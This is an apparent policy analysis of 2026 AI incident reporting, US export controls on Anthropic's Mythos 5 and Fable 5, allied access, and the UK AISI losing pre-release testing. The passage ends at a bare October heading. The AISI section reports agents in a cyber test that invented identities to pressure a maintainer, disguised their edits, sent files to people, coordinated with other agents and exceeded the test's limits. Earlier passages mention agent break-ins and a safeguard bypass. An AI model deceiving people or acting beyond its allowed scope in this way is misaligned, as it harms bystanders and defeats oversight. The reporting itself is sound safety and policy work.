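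Anthropic's visa applications gave the task force its first case and prompted its October 9 demand that companies immediately disclose incidents and repair any harm. The task force called this a national security obligation, but Aydogan notes that the statement mentioned no penalties. Companies still had reason to comply, because after the June export controls on Anthropic's models, a developer that ignored the task force could expect trouble over its next release.

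The task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, was assigned to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards). Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

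A day later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Hoefer's account of them defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. If an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving, the event belongs to ordinary cybersecurity. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) had similarly distinguished harm that an AI system causes from attacks on the system itself.

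The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications both appear to meet this definition, and the activity that OpenAI's team saw in May might too. The practices also cover near misses, events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident without becoming one. Under the practices, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that agents can't alter, find the root cause and write a report before they restart the system. They can share what they learn with the three agencies. The practices cover much more than the California law does, but no company has to follow them.

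At a meeting on November 12, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Officials worried that existing enforcement standards discouraged companies from sharing information. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) described the advice more critically, as encouragement not to punish AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

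Participants at the same meeting considered how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Victims can report incidents that a developer has missed or kept quiet, as Hugging Face did in July. But the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information, was due to expire in December (Constantin, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, 2026).

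### Which reports reached foreign governments

At least two reports from the 2026 incidents went directly to authorities outside the United States, both from OpenAI, which told the European Union about the Hugging Face incident and Australia about the Medicare portal breach. OpenAI emailed the Australian report to a general public inbox a month after discovering the breach. It later apologized and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

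The EU has a reporting law and a market that OpenAI wants to sell in. Australia learned of the incident because the agent had entered an Australian government system. A country with neither a reporting law nor a known victim would have had no similar claim to a report, even if it used the same models and faced the same risk. *Trust but Verify* predicts that many governments will want reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. Such reporting would have covered a serious case in Australia, but it would not have told other countries about the warning signs from May.

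American reporting rules do little to fill this gap. SB 53 allows California to pass incident reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. The federal practices create channels for reporting incidents to three US agencies. None of these arrangements requires the United States to share what it learns about incidents with its allies.

Developers' own promises can also be kept without telling anyone abroad. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) quotes a commitment by Anthropic to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" when a model needed stronger protections. The document also describes Chinese rules with a similar limit, which require AI providers to inform the Chinese authorities about illegal content or misuse.

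Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety, unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Details of how the companies use the agreement were unclear. If it works as intended, a competitor in California may learn of a dangerous flaw before a government in Europe or Asia does.

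Some American reports may reach allies in secret. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force, a Pentagon official is building its reporting system, and the NSA receives reports under the voluntary practices. The NSA has exchanged intelligence with Britain for decades, so a serious warning could reach British officials without a public announcement. Restrictions might prevent them from passing it to AISI's testers or to other countries. Most members of the international testing network have no comparable intelligence relationship with the United States.

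Treating AI incidents as a security matter could make it harder to share reports widely. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) called for a legal duty to report AI incidents that might threaten national security, and compared frontier AI to nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. That approach could persuade a reluctant government to require reports, but it could also lead officials to classify them. The proposal covers only incidents that happen after a model is deployed, so it would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began during an internal test.

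In September, 22 leaders jointly asked for shared incident reports, and the Paris Declaration, another joint statement, includes a pledge on reporting. Until governments set up a working channel for sharing these reports, public reports are the most useful source for most governments. METR's report gives a foreign tester far more detail than an official notice would, but it was published more than six weeks after the attack.

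### GovAI's proposals and the case against wide disclosure

In GovAI's brief, Zaheed Kara makes seven recommendations for improving the American state laws and the EU rules. Two would extend developers' reporting duties to near misses and to events during training, testing and internal use. Those changes would probably have required OpenAI to report what its team saw in May, provided someone recognized its importance.

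The brief also calls for independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to identify who is responsible for an agent. Both requirements respond to problems in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents had carried it out, and METR's data did not capture all of the activity. With better identification, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI days earlier.

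GovAI also proposes trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. Finally, developers would have to plan repairs, regulators would check that they had made them, and the lessons would go to the whole industry. None of the seven recommendations is specifically about telling foreign governments, but they would still help because a government can only pass on reports it has received.

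One objection to wider disclosure is that incident reports can be dangerous. A full account of how an agent entered a system may help criminals do the same, especially before the affected companies have fixed the weakness. It may also reveal what an unreleased model can do, so a government has the same reason to withhold the report as the model.

Governments could reduce this problem by separating the warning from the technical explanation. An early notice could say which organizations were affected, whether the activity had stopped and what others should check. Details of the method could follow after repairs and go only to agencies able to keep them secure. The nuclear notification treaty works similarly. Even a short notice in the first week would have helped Australia, and OpenAI could have sent one before finishing its investigation.

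Liability is harder to deal with. An honest report may record what failed, when engineers knew about it and which safeguards were too weak. Hoefer points out that this information is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer-hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorized access, which is difficult to establish when a model acted by itself, so the risk under that law is lower than it might seem. Regulators and civil courts may still use a company's admissions against it.

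Sharing incident reports across borders could make companies even more reluctant to disclose information, because American regulators cannot promise protection from foreign regulators. Suppose a developer reports an incident in Washington under a safe harbor and the US government passes the report to Brussels. The EU's AI Office could then open an investigation based on information the company gave in confidence. An agreement to share reports would need to specify whether the receiving government could use them for enforcement or only for safety.

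OpenAI reported an incident that the law arguably did not cover, and the AI Office investigated. Other companies may conclude that they should read the law narrowly and wait. But companies have no reason to write better reports if the regulator accepts incomplete ones without question.

Voluntary investigations are vulnerable to the same pressure. METR acknowledged that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this concern had affected how it drafted and redacted its report. It stood by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for its openness. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back, although a company that must admit them may help less than OpenAI did.

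Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law, though it makes reporting mandatory, gives some companies an incentive to avoid it. They recommend making reports cheaper to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest. They also point out that no common standards exist for AI incident reports. Without them, a regulator in Brussels or Canberra might struggle to tell whether an American report describes the same kind of event as one in its own files.

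## The United States restricts access to its strongest models

A reported safety problem can lead a government to cut off foreign access to a model. In June 2026, Amazon warned the White House about a weakness in a new Anthropic model, and about a day later the US government barred all foreigners from using it. This was the most direct link in 2026 between an incident and a loss of foreign access.

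### A voluntary order and a wider circle of users

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI companies to submit their models for 30 days of government testing before general release. An earlier version reportedly asked for 90 days, but lobbying shortened the period, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order was voluntary and explicitly avoided a licensing system. Axios' *Scoop* attributes the decision to avoid licensing to David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, who thought it would let the largest developers shape the rules in their own favor. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on one of these developers.

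At the time, Anthropic had been giving more foreign organizations access to Mythos, its strongest model. Mythos, unveiled in April, is very good at finding weaknesses in software. This can help defenders repair their systems but can also help attackers break in, so Anthropic offered the model only to selected organizations through its Project Glasswing program. On June 2, it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reports that the new organizations included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. The European Union also negotiated access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency.

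Anthropic released a newer model in two versions on June 9. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, with much stronger ones, went on public sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private groups had tested Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release. American and British testers had therefore examined the safeguards, which is much of what supporters of shared evaluation ask for, but foreign users still lost access within a week.

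### From the warning to the return of Fable 5

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that his researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to look for one. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s* (Nolan, 2026) also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the method. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised the matter with it.

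Officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke several times before the government acted on Friday. Sacks later said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. White House officials described the export controls as a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. By both accounts, the government gave Anthropic less than a day to respond to a finding that experts later spent two weeks reviewing.

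A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic required a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

By Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had and who could decide to restore access. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily.

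On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. All of the partners were American companies and agencies, according to Chatham House. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. In exchange, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to contribute to standards for later models.

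| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could then use the models |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released both models | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: selected partners |
| June 12 | Commerce required a license for foreign users | No customers |
| June 26 | Commerce exempted trusted partners | Fable 5: no customers. Mythos 5: selected US organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce lifted the controls | No immediate change |
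| July 1 | Anthropic restored Fable 5 | Fable 5: the public worldwide. Mythos 5: selected US organizations |
| September | ENISA began testing Mythos 5 | Mythos 5: at least one EU agency as well |

The last row matters most for international oversight. After the 18-day formal ban ended on June 30, Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to foreign partners, but it was still coordinating with the government about which of them could have it. The ban affected ENISA, Europe's main cybersecurity agency, for about three months. ENISA got the model only after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and by then Anthropic had a newer version that ENISA could not use.

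Anthropic also promised the US government more than it had before. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to giving designated US agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff to help the testers and computing power for their research. It also promises to notify the government quickly of serious ways around its safeguards. The company hoped this work could become a template for global coordination, but made no similar promise to a foreign government.

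### The "is-informed" letter

Export rules normally apply to everyone who sells a listed product, but the Commerce Department can also send an "is-informed" letter telling a single company that it needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, and the department does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letters often come before broader public rules. No earlier letter had covered all foreigners worldwide.

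Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

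The most disputed step was to treat remote use of a model as an export. A person who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends it text and gets text back, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that using software this way is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the department's website in June. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use. Mayer Brown's lawyers take the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

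The department had also never controlled an AI model as such. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was.

The second legal ground fits the order awkwardly because it concerns military intelligence in a few countries, while the license requirement applied equally to a nurse in Manchester and a bank in Tokyo. The government could answer that spies hide their location, so a ban on only Chinese and Russian users would be easy to evade. This is a fair argument for strict identity checks but a weaker one for refusing known allied agencies.

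Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office, asks whether the department had conducted the interagency review and given the public notice that the 2018 law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

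A lawsuit that might have settled these questions ended without a ruling. On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's legal authority. Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who warned that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Without a ruling, the department can use the same legal theory again, and a short ban is hard to challenge because it may end before a judge rules.

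### Three explanations for the order

The government's stated reason, given in Lutnick's letter, was an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. An official gave Axios a somewhat different reason, that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. On that account, officials mainly wanted time to repair American systems before others could use the models to attack them. Mayer Brown's lawyers, who doubt much of the legal reasoning, accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern.

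Anthropic replied that the danger was small. In its June 12 statement, it said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. After two weeks of review with the government and Amazon, it reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. It had deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and it argued that Amazon's researchers had bypassed only that margin. It still trained a new safeguard that stopped the method more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more ordinary programming requests.

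Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it chose the models and the tests. But the cybersecurity experts who signed the open letter sided with Anthropic, and the company says researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing center, then called CAISI, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Officials have not published evidence that contradicts Anthropic's account. If Anthropic is right, the incident revealed a modest fault, and the government reacted to what it believed the model could do without safeguards.

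Similar disputes are likely to recur because developers and governments have no agreed way to judge how serious such a weakness is. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have proposed scoring each weakness on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover. A low score on the first measure would have supported Anthropic's position in June. But a government worried about unknown uses of a model may not accept a score based on uses researchers have already found.

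The third explanation is that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The company had refused contract terms that would let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record for those measures "slim". The judge found the measures illegal and baseless, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), though a narrower case was still pending in another court.

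Sacks denied that the export order was related to the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth undercut the denial when he wrote, after the order, that every passing day proved he had been right to remove Anthropic from his department. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

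Later events favor security as the main explanation. On June 26, OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, although the Pentagon had not blacklisted it. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos with help from Anthropic's engineers, and Commerce lifted its controls while the Pentagon dispute continued in court. The quarrel may still have affected how the government acted, since it gave Anthropic an order with penalties but only made a request to OpenAI. If officials had trusted Amodei more, they might have settled the matter by phone.

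### How allied governments responded

The British government, led by Keir Starmer, spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes how British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost a tool they used, without warning. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called the country's AI capability the central question for its defense. The government already had a £500 million fund for British AI developers, and the ban strengthened its supporters' case. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, instead criticized Britain for putting safety regulation ahead of building competitive AI. His criticism is awkward for AISI, because its expertise had not given Britain any special claim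 to the model.

The European Commission responded more mildly. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models* (Newman, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, described Europe as an economic opportunity rather than a security risk. Brussels then negotiated with the White House for access to an American company's product (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). The EU's legal powers over models on its market were little help, because they let the Commission question or restrict a model but not force a company to supply one.

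European politicians were less restrained. In France, former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that a country can be unplugged if others own its infrastructure. Party leaders who agree on little else, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, called for European control over AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The EU was already preparing measures to reduce its dependence on American technology. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* concludes that the order reinforced the fear behind those measures, which was that the White House might cut off an important service.

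Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson without blaming Washington. He told reporters on June 14 that "nobody's done anything wrong in this situation", but that countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify" (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). He also wanted "redundancy" in the models that countries use for security and critical systems (Hemmadi, *U.S. controls on Anthropic show need for AI alternatives, not reliance*, 2026). At the G7 summit in France that week, he compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions depended on the same weak points.

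Japan's public response was the calmest. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama had posted that the understanding between the Japanese and American finance ministries had not changed. The Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) records a reporter saying on June 16 that the government and some financial institutions could still use Mythos. That is plausible, because they had received access a week before Mythos 5 came out, and Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models. Japan may therefore have lost less than Britain did, and it also had a direct channel to the US Treasury.

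None of these governments could replace what it had lost. The Decoder notes that European AI companies have fallen behind and that Europe lacks large data centers and the power to run them. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that full independence is neither achievable nor a practical goal. It predicts that Europe will move its national security data to European systems while businesses keep using American ones.

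Chinese models are easier to get. Five US senators warned in an August letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), that allies unsure of American supply might adopt those instead. They noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese developer had roughly doubled after the June order, but that reflects investors' expectations and is weak evidence of what foreign governments did. Their more concrete example is that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate a July attack by OpenAI's agents, because American models refused too many of its requests.

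Allies have some bargaining power. The German Marshall Fund analysis points out that the Netherlands, Japan, Germany and South Korea supply essential parts of the chip industry, and that export controls on frontier AI would not work without them. But withholding chip supplies would be a slow and expensive response to a dispute that lasts 18 days, and no ally is reported to have threatened it.

At the G7 summit, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked the leaders for a US-led coalition with binding safety rules and organized access for its members. Such a group would resemble the nuclear suppliers' club of 1975, except that most of its members would be customers. Chatham House expected talk of the scheme to increase fears of a gap in capability and cybersecurity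 between countries with and without access. It also argues that denying foreign safety institutes access to a model leaves everyone with less evidence in a shared crisis.

### From export controls to approved lists

Other developers could see from the June order what might happen if they refused a government request. OpenAI described its limited release of GPT-5.6 as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It had shown the government what the models could do and shared the names of the participating partners. An administration official had already told Axios that any future model reaching the level of Mythos would need to go through the government before release. That requirement is close to the licensing system Sacks had kept out of the executive order.

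By July, officials were also influencing who could use models under limited release. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. The companies had previously chosen the partners themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. An ally that wanted access now had to satisfy both the company and the US government, and if it was refused, it had no published decision to appeal.

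The senators who wrote in August objected mainly to this uncertainty. They accepted that the government might have had real security concerns in June, but asked for public standards, a way for companies to challenge decisions and a plan to avoid cutting off allied users. They also wanted officials to explain how they would distinguish an isolated weakness from an unacceptable danger. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, saw a problem for incident reporting, because developers might tell the government less about their models if disclosures could lead to a ban.

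The White House completed its testing framework under the June 2 order in early August, meeting the order's deadline, and officials were discussing next steps. According to Stanciuc, the framework covers cybersecurity, particularly whether a model can carry out attacks. Regular testing before release could prevent another sudden ban, because the government would learn about a model's abilities before foreigners came to depend on it. It could also lead to more restrictions, since a test designed to measure hacking ability will mostly give officials reasons to limit access. Because the terms were still secret, allies could not tell whether a good result would entitle them to the model.

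### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, the government's concern extended from models to the discoveries people make with them. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and state secrets private. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public.

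In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. An intelligence agency has reason to want such findings kept quiet, because it needs time to protect its own government's communications and may be able to read other governments' messages until they fix their systems. Allies also need time to protect their communications, but the agency could read their messages too.

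The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If researchers elsewhere find the same weaknesses, a pause mainly delays the people who would repair them. The NSA could reply that even a few months' lead helps governments that have many systems to replace. Her argument is strongest when a weakness affects encryption used in many countries, because each country must then repair its own systems and needs to know what to fix.

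## Britain loses and regains early access to American models

AISI, the British institute that tests American models, had a safety incident of its own in 2026. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent in a hacking test had tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. Five weeks later, Anthropic launched a model without letting AISI test it first, and by late September the White House wanted other new models withheld from AISI too.

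### AISI's own testing incident

AISI was measuring how well models could break into a cyber range, a simulated network where an agent has to find something, such as protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs, using seven models, that compared an existing range with a new one. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking, so it was testing the models in a form the public cannot buy.

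In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures may overstate how much more likely Mythos 5 is to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the runs were not independent. A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions during one long effort. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

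In the most serious case, the agent researched an open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. It also sent people files in the hope that they, or their AI coding tools, would run them. AISI found no resulting harm. A human reviewer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. But AISI admitted that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

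AISI largely conceded that its own choices produced much of this behavior. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the test, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. AISI could not say when, or whether, the agents understood that their targets were real. OpenAI published its own account of the incident, according to Noqta (2026). AISI was still investigating with both developers and planned an outside review by METR, which also examined the Hugging Face break-in.

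In July, general security monitoring raised an alert three days after the behavior began, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, and AISI is adding controls on what agents can reach, which its other evaluations already had. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. AISI is checking that each task has a legitimate solution and searching its older tests for similar behavior it might have missed.

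Both sides of the access debate could cite the incident. An American official could use it to argue against lending a foreign institute a model with its filters off, since the agents' mistakes reached users of GitHub, an American platform. AISI's supporters could reply that a second tester had found something important. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 more than six weeks earlier, and AISI said it had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way.

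### The models AISI did not receive

Before September, AISI had regularly tested Anthropic's models ahead of release. In April it published results for an early version of Mythos, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, according to The Next Web. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, and that this had helped identify risks in advance (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

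Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for approved partners only. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the model as having relaxed safeguards. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given it to AISI before launch, although comparable American organizations had access. Anthropic said in its announcement, which Stan quotes, that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", so AISI was one of many foreign bodies without it. The company added that it was working with the government to include more domestic and international partners.

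OpenAI was still cooperating at that point, and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in early September. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had requested that American testing come first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to that week's launches. If that link is right, the report came too late for AISI to test those models before release, and the request could affect only AISI's access to less restricted versions and to future models.

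| Model | Launch | Did AISI have it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | By June 2026 | Yes, according to a minister |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Reportedly not |

### The American reasons and the British reply

A senior administration official gave Politico three reasons for the request. The developers were American, the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and US review had been the policy for every new frontier model.

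The second reason is the strongest, and an official had defended the June export controls on Anthropic on similar grounds. But it better supports limiting general use than excluding a small group of testers who are looking for the same dangers. American officials might answer that AISI is part of the British government, and that they cannot control who else in that government learns what the model finds.

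*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, who told The Guardian that the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If Irving is right, keeping a model from AISI removes a small risk of a leak but leaves a much larger risk of theft from the companies in California.

The June executive order partly supports the claim about existing policy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says the order foresaw a voluntary preview for the US government before any other trusted partner, with a classified threshold for the models it covered. Yet AISI tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. That could fit with the order if American testers went first and left AISI some time before the launch. In that case, the change in September was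 to the amount of time AISI had left.

The official's point that the companies are American is about control more than safety. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride expected more models to be withheld and called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Preston Byrne, a lawyer, blamed British regulation of online speech instead, but the official did not mention it among the reasons given to Politico.

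The British government avoided a public quarrel. After the Mythos 5.1 launch, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". The Financial Times reported that officials privately feared American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, an American-only review would leave out the better-equipped tester. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, said that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. A British law could require testing for models on the British market, but it would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was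 not offering to British customers.

### No known link to AISI's incident

None of these accounts connects AISI's July incident with its loss of access. The Next Web mentioned both in the same September article but did not say one had led to the other. The official who spoke to Politico gave no reason related to AISI's conduct. Only the timing suggests a link. An Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 actions, and four weeks after AISI published its report, Anthropic became the first developer known to withhold a major model from the institute.

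A general restriction on foreign organizations fits the other facts better than a grievance against AISI does. AISI's report also involved an OpenAI model, yet OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra about a month later. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had nothing to do with the incident, but it could not get Mythos 5.1 either. The incident may have made the restriction easier to defend inside the US government, but this is a guess.

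### What AISI loses by waiting

A model such as Mythos 5.1 has no public launch, so AISI cannot get access by waiting for one. It can buy access to a public model on the first day, but the filters will be on. AISI could switch them off for its July tests only because it was a trusted testing partner.

Late access also gives AISI less time to repeat its tests. The early version of Mythos completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. By standard statistical methods, that result is consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. AISI would need roughly 80 attempts to estimate a rate near 30 percent to within 10 percentage points. If AISI starts on launch day, attackers can use the model before those attempts are finished.

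AISI can also compare models' hacking ability by having each attempt the same simulated attack. If it cannot test one of them, it may not know whether that ability rose gradually or jumped with that release, which makes it harder to tell British banks and hospitals how quickly they need to improve their defenses.

But testing after release is still useful, as AISI's discovery in July showed. For some dangers, AISI may learn more from testing an unfiltered model a month after launch than a filtered one a week before. An agreement that promised only "early access" could therefore give AISI less than it had in July.

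### The reversal in October

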